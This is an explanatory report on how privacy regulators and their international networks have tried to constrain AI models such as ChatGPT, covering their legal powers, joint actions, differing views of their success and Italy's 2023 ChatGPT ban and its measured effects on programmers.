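# How networks of national regulators have tried to constrain globally deployed AI models

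## How privacy regulators work together and what powers they have

Privacy regulators, also called data protection authorities, are public bodies that enforce privacy law in a country, province or state. Since 2023, many of them have tried to influence how companies build and run large AI models, starting with ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. They have published joint demands, run shared inquiries and, in a few cases, caused a product to be temporarily withdrawn from a national market.

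A company usually trains a model in the United States or China, then offers that same model over the internet almost everywhere. A privacy regulator's power, however, stops at its own border. Italy's privacy regulator can give orders about the data of people in Italy, but it has no inspectors in San Francisco and no automatic right to have an American court enforce its fines.

Regulators have responded by working through informal networks, standing groups that share information and act together without a treaty or any power to bind one another. The members' legal powers, alone and together, are the first factor in whether such networks have changed what companies do and whether similar networks could help oversee the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

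### Why privacy law applies to AI models

Privacy statutes protect personal data, which broadly means any information about an identifiable person. Developers train large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, on huge quantities of web text full of such data, including names, biographies and forum posts. Users then type in more, such as their own medical worries and their colleagues' names, and the company may store those chats or train on them. The models also produce sentences about real people, some of them false. In the EU and Canada, personal data does not fall outside the law merely because somebody has posted it publicly.

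The resulting duties go well beyond secrecy. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, examined whether OpenAI had valid consent for the personal information it collected and whether it took reasonable steps to keep ChatGPT's output about people accurate. It also examined whether people could see and correct their information, and how long the company kept it. These questions cover much of how a developer builds and operates a chatbot, but privacy regulators have no obvious authority over capabilities that don't involve personal data, such as a model's skill at finding software flaws.

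### How a regulator claims a company abroad

OpenAI disputed the Canadian offices' jurisdiction. Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, applies to a foreign organisation that has a "real and substantial connection" to the country. The offices found that connection in OpenAI's Canadian users and paying subscribers, in the terms of service that apply to those users, and in the personal information passing between Canada and the United States. They held that the law can apply to a web service with no physical presence in the country.

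OpenAI's harder argument was that Canadian law could not govern training done before it released ChatGPT in Canada on 30 November 2022. It said that it had no staff or establishment there before that date. The offices answered that the training had relied partly on personal information from people in Canada or from Canadian websites, that it was inseparable from the commercial service that followed, and that OpenAI still held the datasets and still trained on them. On this reasoning, a company that scrapes the web and later launches in a country is subject to that country's law for the earlier scraping too.

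The company also argued that the statutes do not cover answers people generate for personal or domestic purposes. The offices replied that this exemption protects individuals and that an organisation running a commercial service cannot rely on it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) achieves a similar result more directly, by applying to any company, wherever located, that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

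Even when regulators have legal jurisdiction over a company, they have less power over it if it has no presence in their country. Regulators in several countries pursued Clearview AI, an American firm that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the web, and they have had trouble collecting their fines. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Jahangir (2026), in *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes*, that enforcement abroad is "virtually impossible" without support from authorities in the company's own country. Regulators do control market access, the company's ability to offer its product locally. Threatening that access matters a lot to a firm that sells subscriptions in the country, but hardly at all to one with no customers there.

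### The informal networks

The largest network is the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), which began in 1979 as an international conference of privacy commissioners. It has more than 140 member authorities from over 90 countries, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025 AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). Its only legal basis is a set of rules that its members adopt. Canada's commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, chairs it and the Philippine authority runs its secretariat, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Newsletter* (2026). The United States has no federal data protection authority, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency that also handles privacy cases, and California's privacy agency both have votes, JD Supra reported.

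Members of the Global Privacy Assembly meet once a year and vote on resolutions. In September 2025 Australia's regulator sponsored the *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which concerns the data that developers use to train AI models. Italy and Canada were among the co-sponsors. The French regulator, CNIL, noted in *AI and Education* that members adopted another resolution in November 2026, on agentic AI, which refers to systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

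It is harder for the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) to speak as a body between meetings. The *Adopted Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024) requires the executive committee to give members at least seven days to comment on a draft statement, then fourteen days to abstain or opt out. If more than 10% do either, or about fifteen of the roughly 140 members, the statement cannot carry the GPA's name. Willing members may still publish it under their own names, and statements issued by a list of named signatories are not subject to the threshold.

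Most of the work on specific companies happens in the Global Privacy Assembly's International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group, which has been permanent since 2019. The authorities of Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway chair it together. Its main tool is the closed enforcement session, where regulators discuss current concerns. The assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025) lists ChatGPT among the subjects for 2022–23. The group also keeps a handbook on cooperation and a map of cross-border cases. It seems short of resources. In the year to July 2025 it held one closed session, on children's privacy, and the case map had no entries after mid-2024.

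Members who want to exchange confidential evidence can join a separate scheme, set out in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Global Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement* (2019). Participants promise their "best efforts" to help and agree to keep what they receive confidential. The arrangement creates no legally binding obligations, and a participant may refuse a request at its sole discretion, for instance because it is short of staff or has no interest in the matter. The Global Privacy Assembly lists only 19 participants. Ireland and the United Kingdom have joined, but France and Italy, two of the more active authorities on AI, have not. Some authorities have no legal power to enter a binding version, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Become a participant in Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement*.

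The Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN) is more of a working-level group for investigators. It grew out of the *Recommendation of the Council on Cross-border Co-operation* (2007), in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, urged its members to foster an "informal network" of privacy enforcers. OECD recommendations are political commitments without legal force, and this one leaves authorities free to decline each other's requests. Eleven authorities founded GPEN in March 2010, according to *Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN)*, a page by the Polish regulator, UODO. It now has about 75 authorities from 54 countries, according to *International privacy networks*, by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

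GPEN's best-known activity is its annual sweep, in which members check many websites and apps against the same list of questions. In the 2025 sweep, on children's privacy, 27 authorities examined 876 sites and apps, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Regulators can use a sweep to decide where to look, but it is not a formal investigation. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Enforcement cooperation repository* says GPEN's online forum and document library are for non-confidential material. Members therefore need another channel to exchange evidence.

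The privacy regulators of the G7 countries have held a roundtable every year since 2021. It is small enough for real conversation and includes American officials. Japan's regulator and the FTC co-chair its enforcement group, which promotes bilateral and multilateral cooperation agreements, according to CNIL (2026). The results on enforcement are modest. In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2026), adopted in Paris in June, the regulators welcomed information sharing "where possible" and a Japanese-run repository of enforcement cases that were already public.

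### The European Data Protection Board and the one-stop-shop

The European Data Protection Board is the most formal of these networks. The GDPR established it as an EU body with its own legal personality. Its members are the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The Board issues guidelines and opinions, much as the GPA adopts resolutions. It can also settle disputes between its members by vote, and the losing authority has to comply.

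That power matters because of the one-stop-shop, the rule that puts a single authority in charge of a company's cross-border use of data. It works like this:

1. The authorities identify the company's main establishment in the EU, which is normally its central administration there. The regulator of that country becomes the lead authority. For most large American technology companies this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.
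2. Someone in Spain, say, complains to the Spanish authority. If the case is cross-border, the lead authority handles it, and Spain's regulator stays involved as an "authority concerned".
3. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to all the authorities concerned.
4. They have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.
5. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the Board decides the point, ordinarily by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must issue a final decision in line with the Board's ruling.

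In the last step, the Board can overrule a national regulator. Ireland's regulator proposed no fine in a case about Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States. Other authorities objected, and the Board instructed the Irish regulator to impose one. In May 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion.

The rule has two exceptions. First, a company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national regulator may act against it separately. Clearview said it had no presence in Europe, and OpenAI did not move its European users under an Irish subsidiary until February 2024. Second, in exceptional circumstances that require urgent action, any authority may impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months, and it may ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Otherwise, much depends on how quickly and firmly the lead authority acts.

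### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

In a joint statement, several regulators set out what they expect of companies without creating any new legal duty. When 61 authorities issued one on AI-generated imagery in February 2026, Zanfir-Fortuna told Jahangir that no international mechanism with legal effect bound the signatories, whereas EU cooperation is "legally defined and mandated". Joint statements can still lead to talks with companies. In August 2023, twelve members of the GPA's working group signed one on scraping, the automated copying of data from websites, and then met social media companies to discuss it. In October 2024, sixteen authorities signed a concluding statement, which added the expectation that companies obey privacy law when they use personal information, including information from their own platforms, to develop large language models.

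Several regulators can use a shared questionnaire to ask a company the same questions, as EU authorities did with OpenAI. This saves effort on both sides and makes the answers comparable. Whether the company has to reply depends on each regulator's national powers.

Regulators can investigate the same conduct in parallel or jointly. In parallel investigations, each regulator runs its own inquiry, may share evidence with the others, and can reach a different conclusion. In a joint investigation, the regulators run one inquiry and pool the evidence, but each applies its own law. The four Canadian offices investigated OpenAI jointly to combine their expertise and avoid duplicating work for themselves and the company.

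In a negotiated pause, a company agrees to suspend a practice while a regulator examines it. Ireland's privacy regulator obtained pauses from Meta and X in 2024. A pause spares the company a formal order, and the regulator doesn't have to defend one in court at short notice.

A temporary ban is an urgent order that stops a service, or its use of personal data, in one country until the company meets certain conditions. The order usually applies to the data use, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the company may have to withdraw the service.

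Under the GDPR, a fine can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Large firms fear the percentage most. Fines usually come after years of inquiry, and companies can appeal, as OpenAI did in Rome against a €15 million fine from Italy's authority. A temporary ban can take effect within days, so a company may feel pressure from it sooner than from a measure with greater legal force.

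A regulator's most powerful instrument is an order to delete data or a model. A stored dataset is simple to delete, but what a trained model has learned from any one person's data is spread across billions of numerical settings, and engineers have no reliable way to remove it. The regulator may therefore have to order the deletion of the whole model. The FTC did this in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had built face-recognition models from its users' pictures. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that national authorities may in some cases order the erasure of an AI model developed with unlawfully processed data. A company can comply with a national ban by switching off its service in that country, but if it deletes the only copy of a model, the model is gone everywhere. Companies would therefore probably fight a deletion order harder than any other.

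### Orders and recommendations

Few regulators have all of these powers. Canada's federal commissioner can investigate, compel evidence and publish findings, but under PIPEDA can only recommend changes. If the company ignores the recommendation, the commissioner or the person who complained must go to the Federal Court, which considers the case afresh and can order changes or award damages. This can take years. The commissioner found against Facebook in April 2019 over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of users, but did not win a court ruling until September 2024.

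| Authority | Can it order a company to change a practice? | Can it impose a fine itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's federal commissioner | No, it recommends and can apply to a court | No |
| Quebec's commission | Yes | Yes, up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| British Columbia's and Alberta's commissioners | Yes | No |
| National authorities under the GDPR | Yes, including a ban on processing | Yes, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

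A company may follow a recommendation from a regulator that cannot fine it if it wants good relations or fears the publicity. A recommendation also carries more weight when the regulator acts alongside others. In the OpenAI investigation, Canada's federal privacy office could only recommend a change, but Quebec's commission, which took part and had the same evidence, could order one for people in Quebec.

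## Four views of what the networks have achieved

Regulators, campaigners, companies and scholars disagree about whether these limited powers have changed AI products. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because the groups define success differently.

### Regulators

Many regulators believe they get more from a company by talking to it before a launch than by fining it afterwards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission works on AI mainly in this way, which it described in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) as a "voluntary, engagement-driven model". A company tells the commission about a planned product and hands over its risk assessments. Staff look for problems under the GDPR and recommend changes while the company can still redesign the product fairly cheaply. The Data Protection Commission (2026) said it had dealt with about 180 AI products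 and services between 2021 and 2025. Dale Sunderland, one of its commissioners, told a Dublin conference that companies had accepted its recommendations "for the most part", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026).

In an award application, the *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), the commission explained why it thinks companies listen to its advice. It had made 97 recommendations to companies including Google, Apple, OpenAI and Meta. It had also asked the European Data Protection Board how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the Board issued an opinion in December 2024. The commission argued that companies therefore knew its advice was "an agreed and harmonised approach across Europe". A company that disliked the advice had less reason to hope for a more lenient answer from another country's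 authority.

Meta is the commission's main example. In 2024 it paused a plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), by the time Meta went ahead in May 2025 it had notified all its users, given them longer to object, and improved its filters on the training data and the model's output. LinkedIn also changed a training plan after the commission raised concerns, according to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*.

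The commission announced a bigger concession on 4 December 2026, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026). Several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts. They have now given the commission "clear commitments" not to. This would stop a use of data altogether, which a better notice or objection form does not do. But the commitments are still promises, and outsiders can't easily check what goes into a training run.

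Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, reached a similar position with fewer powers. In his March 2026 speech *Building trust*, he said that not every matter needs "a full, resource-heavy investigation" and that early engagement is sometimes more efficient. He cited PowerSchool, an education software company that promised better security after a data breach. He also cited a joint investigation by four Canadian offices, after which TikTok agreed to explain its data use more clearly and improve its age checks.

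Two months later the same four offices published their findings on ChatGPT. In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, Dufresne (2026) called the complaint "well founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but had made or promised changes that would satisfy him. He also expected the findings to influence how other companies design their AI products.

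Regulators also see joint action as beneficial to companies. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (2026) said that joint initiatives "help provide regulatory certainty" when it announced the February 2026 statement on AI-generated imagery.

None of these regulators claims that persuasion is enough. When a member of parliament asked what would happen if a company missed a deadline, Dufresne replied, "We have to count on their collaboration," according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He thought this was working so far, but wanted the power to make orders. The Irish commission went to court when X would not cooperate over its training data.

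Most of the evidence for the regulators' view comes from the regulators themselves. A count of recommendations doesn't distinguish a clearer privacy notice from a decision to leave data out of training. Outsiders rarely see a company's original plan, so they usually can't tell how much the regulator changed it or whether the company would have changed it anyway.

### Campaigners

noyb, an Austrian group founded by the privacy activist Max Schrems, looked at the same Meta case and saw a failure. Under the GDPR a company needs a legal basis to use personal data. One possible basis is consent, where people opt in. Another is "legitimate interest", where the company weighs its own interests against those of the people affected, who can then only opt out. Meta relied on legitimate interest. noyb argued that the law required consent, and that consent was practical as well: with so many users, Meta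 could learn European languages even if only 10% agreed.

On this view, a better objection form improves a system that should not exist. noyb judged Meta's final plan against its own reading of the law, whereas the Irish commission compared the plan with Meta's first one. noyb complained that some authorities had become a "messenger for Meta" by urging people to opt out while saying little about whether the training was legal. It concluded that campaign groups would have to go to court themselves.

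Campaigners were no more impressed by the Board's opinion. noyb summarised it as "if you comply with the law, everything is fine", according to heise online's *EU data protection directive on AI*, and added that, as far as it knew, none of the big AI companies did comply. The London-based campaign group Privacy International had told the Board that developers trained models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude "without sufficient legal basis". Two German state commissioners confirmed that the opinion did not address whether any specific model already on the market was lawful.

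noyb's broader complaint is that regulators rarely punish anyone. It calculated in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that 1.3% of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The figure was 0.26% in Ireland and 0.03% in the Netherlands. noyb also surveyed privacy professionals. About 67% said that a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and about 62% said that fines against other organisations would influence their company. The second result matters more for AI. If it is right, a single fine could change the behaviour of companies that no regulator has investigated, which a confidential recommendation cannot do.

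The 1.3% figure covers every sector, and the total includes complaints that may have been trivial or unfounded. The survey measured what professionals believe, which may differ from what their employers would do.

There is also a dispute about why fines are rare. noyb blames a lack of political will. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found in *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* that authorities were short of money and staff. noyb counters that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant rise in fines. This is some evidence against the money explanation, but it comes from only one country.

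Campaigners are divided about cooperation between regulators. Schrems said in noyb's *Data Protection Day* that GDPR enforcement is "only as strong as its weakest link", because active authorities depend on slower ones in cross-border cases. But noyb's two biggest cases against Meta ended in fines of almost €1.6 billion only after they had gone to the European Data Protection Board, which can overrule a lead authority. So noyb's record supports cooperation when the group can bind its members, though noyb distrusts cooperation that ends in guidance.

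*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a privacy specialist's essay published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, gives some support to both camps. It credits regulators with real changes at OpenAI and Meta, but counts only one final European decision on ChatGPT's launch period, which has since been annulled. It distinguishes engagement that improves one company's practices from enforcement that makes the rules clear to the whole market.

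The rules may also change before the courts clarify them. In October 2026 EU governments agreed a negotiating position that would make more personal data available for AI training (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the text as making the use of personal data "in the context of AI" generally lawful, with few real safeguards beyond those that already apply. The text is not yet law, but if it were adopted in that form, much of the training that campaigners call illegal would be legal, and regulators would lose one of their main arguments in talks with companies.

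Privacy International is a little more open-minded than noyb about what existing law can do. Its *Collateral Damage* (2026) called the investigations into Grok, the chatbot used to make sexualised images of real people, "an important test" of whether current European law can "meaningfully constrain" such products.

### Companies and their allies

Companies object that regulators are overreaching, first of all in the jurisdiction they claim. OpenAI's argument about training done before launch is a serious one, although the Canadian offices rejected it. If every country whose residents appear in the training data can regulate the training of a single global model, the company has to satisfy all of them, which in practice means following the strictest country's rules. Companies have also had some success in court. According to Wilson Sonsini, OpenAI's law firm, a Rome court in March 2026 annulled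 Italy's fine against OpenAI and an order to run a media campaign.

Companies also say that regulators contradict one another. Claudia Canelles Quaroni of CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, welcomed the Board's view that legitimate interest can justify AI training. But she warned that the opinion left national authorities so much discretion that they might interpret the law inconsistently, Tech Monitor reported. She also asked for "greater legal clarity and a practical framework", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The BVDW, a German digital industry association, complained to heise online that the Board's 36-page opinion left essential questions unanswered.

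Meta's 2025 AI training plan shows how regulators in the same network can diverge. Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, took the Irish commission's statement to mean that it did not object to the plan. Hamburg's authority then sent Meta a "hearing letter", so companies could not assume that Ireland's view was final. Dufresne acknowledged that even the Canadian offices, which had investigated ChatGPT together, reached different conclusions because their laws differ.

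Companies complain most publicly about delay. According to heise online, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said after the Board's opinion that he was having to tell his teams to launch new AI products "everywhere except the EU". Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, called regulators "frustratingly" slow. Quaroni added that models need good data to be accurate and to reflect European society. By this reasoning, Europeans get the product later and it reflects their society less well. noyb replied that OpenAI and Mistral had built better models than Meta's without access to social media data.

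The claims about delay are hard to assess. Only the company knows whether a product was ready and whether a regulator was the reason for holding it back, and a company that wants looser rules has a motive to blame regulators. The complaints also point to different remedies. Regulators that overreach should have less power over foreign companies, while those that contradict one another should coordinate more, perhaps through one body that can decide for all of them. Clegg himself asked national authorities to apply the Board's shared principles "quickly, pragmatically and transparently".

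### Scholars of regulatory networks

Scholars were arguing about networks of regulators long before ChatGPT. Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international law, made the best-known case for them in *A New World Order* (2004). She began with what she called the globalisation paradox, that people need more government at the global level because crime, pollution and financial crises cross borders, but few want to give power to a distant world authority.

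Slaughter argued that national officials could do much of this governing together. She saw the state as a collection of separate institutions, whose regulators, judges and legislators deal directly with their counterparts abroad. They exchange information, help with each other's cases and gradually bring their rules closer together. Each official keeps their domestic legal powers and remains accountable at home.

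She also explained why officials would cooperate without a treaty. People who meet repeatedly learn to trust one another and come to care about their reputation in the group. Experienced regulators train newer ones. A network doesn't need its own enforcement powers, because its members can already enforce the law in their own countries. The Canadian ChatGPT investigation fits this description well.

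Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor at the University of Virginia, challenged this optimism in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He accepted that networks are good at sharing information and at technical cooperation, but doubted that regulators behave in them as independent experts. Regulators answer to legislatures and governments at home, which care about domestic industry and voters, so regulators pursue national interests in the networks.

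Verdier identified two situations in which this causes trouble. In the first, every country would gain from a common standard, but each wants the version that suits its own firms. In the second, countries agree on a standard, but each has a reason to enforce it leniently on its own firms while hoping that others will be strict. An informal network has no strong way to settle the dispute in the first case or punish the cheating in the second.

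One of Verdier's cases was the Basel Committee, a network of banking supervisors, which agreed in 1988 on how much capital international banks should hold. The agreement followed a deal between the United States and Britain, whose financial markets foreign banks needed access to. He attributes much of the result to the power of those two countries rather than to the committee.

Applied to AI and privacy, his argument suggests that regulators will agree easily when the company is foreign to all of them. OpenAI is foreign to both Canada and Italy, so neither regulator has to worry about harming a national champion by criticising it. Agreement should be harder for countries that host the companies, such as the United States or Ireland, but the others most need those countries' help when a company refuses to comply.

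Abraham Newman, a political scientist who studied privacy regulators themselves, took a position between these views. In *Building Transnational Civil Liberties* (2008), he argued that a network of national authorities helped bring about the EU's 1995 data protection law despite resistance from industry and some governments. The authorities had an unusual advantage because several of them could block data transfers to countries with weaker rules. Newman attributed the network's influence to its members' powers at home and their willingness to use them.

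### Five questions that separate the views

The clearest disagreement is over whether regulators changed products or only delayed them. Meta's year-long pause was a success for regulators if the later training was meaningfully different, and only a delay for companies if it was not. By noyb's standard it was a failure either way, because Meta still did not ask for consent. Settling the disagreement requires comparing what a company did before and after regulators intervened, ignoring changes that affect only its policy documents.

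Even a real change might not show that it helped for regulators to act together, because Italy could ban a chatbot and Ireland could negotiate with Meta without other regulators. The Irish commission's claim about the Board's opinion is more specific and easier to test. If it is right, companies should give way more readily after regulators have agreed on a position than before.

Most of the regulators' successes involve companies that chose to cooperate, so cases in which a company refuses or appeals are a harder test. Companies such as Clearview AI have little to lose in a country by refusing, and on appeal a court may examine the regulator's order in detail.

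Regulators also hope that changes will spread from one country to the rest of the world or from one company to its competitors. A company that trains one global model might find it simplest to adopt the strictest rule everywhere, but it might equally only add a form for European users.

It is least certain whether any of this applies to the safety of frontier AI. Dufresne cited the International AI Safety Report in his March speech and argued that privacy authorities should help shape how AI "is deployed, used, and governed". Ireland's reviews before launch resemble the safety testing of models before release. But governments have more at stake in leading on AI than in the wording of a privacy notice, and Verdier expects networks to fail in that situation.

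The entries below are what the arguments of the people discussed here imply. None of them made their predictions in this form, and Slaughter and Verdier were writing about other fields.

| Question | Regulators | Campaigners | Companies | Slaughter | Verdier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did products change, or only timetables? | Products, often before launch | Notices and forms, while the disputed data use continued | Mostly timetables | Products, as regulators learn from one another | Products, where change is cheap or a large market insists |
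| Did acting together add anything? | Yes, agreed advice carries more weight | Little, unless the group can bind its members | More demands, which still conflict | Yes, through trust and shared evidence | Some, while national interests align |
| Do orders survive refusal and appeal? | Usually no order is needed, and courts are there as a backup | They could, if authorities issued more of them | Often not, where regulators overreach | More often, with help from foreign counterparts | Only if a state with power over the company backs them |
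| Do changes spread? | Yes, to other products and companies | Mainly after fines and court rulings | Unevenly, with some products kept out of strict markets | Yes, as rules converge | Only where states or companies gain from a common standard |
| Does this apply to safety? | Partly, through early review | Only with binding powers | Yes, including the conflicts and delays | Yes, networks suit fast-moving technical problems | For sharing information, but not for restraining national champions |

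## Temporary bans and negotiated pauses

Bans and pauses have a start and usually an end, so they are the easiest cases for examining whether regulators changed AI products or only delayed them. Between 2023 and 2025, regulators wholly or partly stopped products or training plans at OpenAI, Meta, X and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Company and practice | Where | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
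| OpenAI, running ChatGPT | Italy | 30 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 |
| Meta, training on public posts | EU and EEA | 14 June 2024 | 27 May 2025 |
| Meta, training on public posts | Brazil | 2 July 2024 | 30 August 2024 |
| X, training Grok on public posts | EU and EEA | 8 August 2024 | None, but it covers only three months of posts |
| DeepSeek, running its chatbot | Italy | 30 January 2025 | Still in force in March 2026 |
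| DeepSeek, new app downloads | South Korea | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 |

(The EEA is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.)

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to the lawyers Liguori and Foco (2023), the Garante opened an urgent inquiry on its own initiative after the breach and heavy press coverage.

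The order was only two pages long, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023). The Garante objected that OpenAI gave people no privacy notice and had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT's answers were sometimes wrong, and that nothing kept children from using it. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy.

On 11 April the Garante set its conditions for lifting the order. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement from the next day, gives the deadlines:

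- By 30 April, OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, and put it where people could read it before signing up. New users in Italy had to declare that they were over 18, and existing users had to pass an age gate when they returned.
- By the same date, it had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on either consent or legitimate interest.
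- It also had to give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. Non-users needed an easy way to object to the use of their data, and users needed one too if OpenAI chose legitimate interest.
- By 15 May, it had to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, in agreement with the Garante.
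- By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for proper age verification, with the system working by 30 September.

The Garante had leverage because it could restrict OpenAI's access to the Italian market. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so any other national regulator could have issued a similar order. OpenAI had reason to take that possibility seriously, because authorities in France, Spain and several German states opened inquiries that spring.

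OpenAI told the Garante on 28 April that it had complied, and restored ChatGPT in Italy the same day. It had published a fuller privacy notice, let users keep their conversations out of training, and put an objection form on its website. A new screen asked Italians to confirm their age. OpenAI said it could erase false statements about people but had no technical means of correcting them, a limitation the Garante's conditions allowed for.

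Of these changes, the age screen was for Italy, the objection form was for people across Europe, and the setting that kept conversations out of training was available everywhere.

Most of the controls remained after the ban ended, but two of the later conditions, age verification and an information campaign, caused problems. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, reports that OpenAI hired a company called Yoti to check ages using a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. The Garante was still asking about the system in October 2023. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had added only a screen that a child could click through, though the Cross-Border Data Forum essay credits the ban with producing age verification in that time. OpenAI ran the information campaign without first agreeing it with the Garante, which thought it too short and too limited to reach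 the public. That became one ground for the fine that a Rome court later annulled.

The ban did not settle its most important question, which was whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models. The Garante had acted partly because it saw no such basis, but it only required OpenAI to name a different one, which the company could do by rewriting a document. OpenAI did not have to retrain or withdraw any model. According to Chiara, the company told the Garante that 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Users could switch off training on their conversations, but this did not affect that data. When the Garante finished its investigation in November 2024, it left Ireland's regulator to decide whether legitimate interest justified the training and to deal with the problem of false statements, which the Garante considered a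 continuing breach.

OpenAI might have made some of the changes anyway. On 1 March 2023, a month before the ban, it had stopped training by default on data that customers sent through its programming interface, and offering ordinary users a similar choice would have been a natural next step. The Cross-Border Data Forum essay says that none of the changes would have happened voluntarily, but no one outside the company can know that. Still, the changes came soon after the ban and matched the Garante's list, which is good evidence that the ban mattered. For instance, OpenAI had little commercial reason to build an objection form for people who weren't its customers.

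The Garante had used the same power two months earlier against a much smaller company. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, because the app did not check ages and could give children unsuitable replies. Luka added an age check, but when the Garante fined the company €5 million in 2025, it found that the check still had flaws.

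### What the ban cost Italian programmers

The ChatGPT ban gave economists an unusual natural experiment, because one country lost the service overnight while its neighbours kept it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University studied the effect on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and where every public action has a time stamp.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that software releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, fell by around 50% in Italy in the first two business days after the country's ChatGPT ban. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Only about 2.4% of this group published a release on a typical day, so the fall was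 about 1.2 percentage points. It was no longer detectable from the third business day, and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It used data on more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April, stopping before the Easter holiday. Its difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally.

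This time they found no significant effect on overall output, but Italians closed fewer issues, which are the bug reports and requests attached to a project. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%.

Surprisingly, less experienced programmers, whose accounts were created in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, after which the effect shrank. Project owners also accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these programmers had been losing time to wrong answers, but can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

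Both papers found a jump in Italian interest in tools for bypassing the block, such as virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, also kept working. The studies therefore measure the effect of losing one popular service on people who had alternatives.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) made a longer comparison and found a larger loss. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. When Italians lost ChatGPT, their productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. After access returned, they reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6% more. Beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT,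 the reverse of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to see the effect of losing a tool, since software projects have long cycles of design, coding and testing. That seems right, but a four-month window also gives Italy more time to diverge from France and Portugal for other reasons. The loss in the first week was probably small, and a loss of a few per cent over the month is plausible. Neither study estimates the value of the privacy Italians gained.

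The ban cut off users, although OpenAI was the one accused of breaking the law. A regulator can avoid much of this disruption by pausing the training of a future model instead, because people can keep using the current one.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

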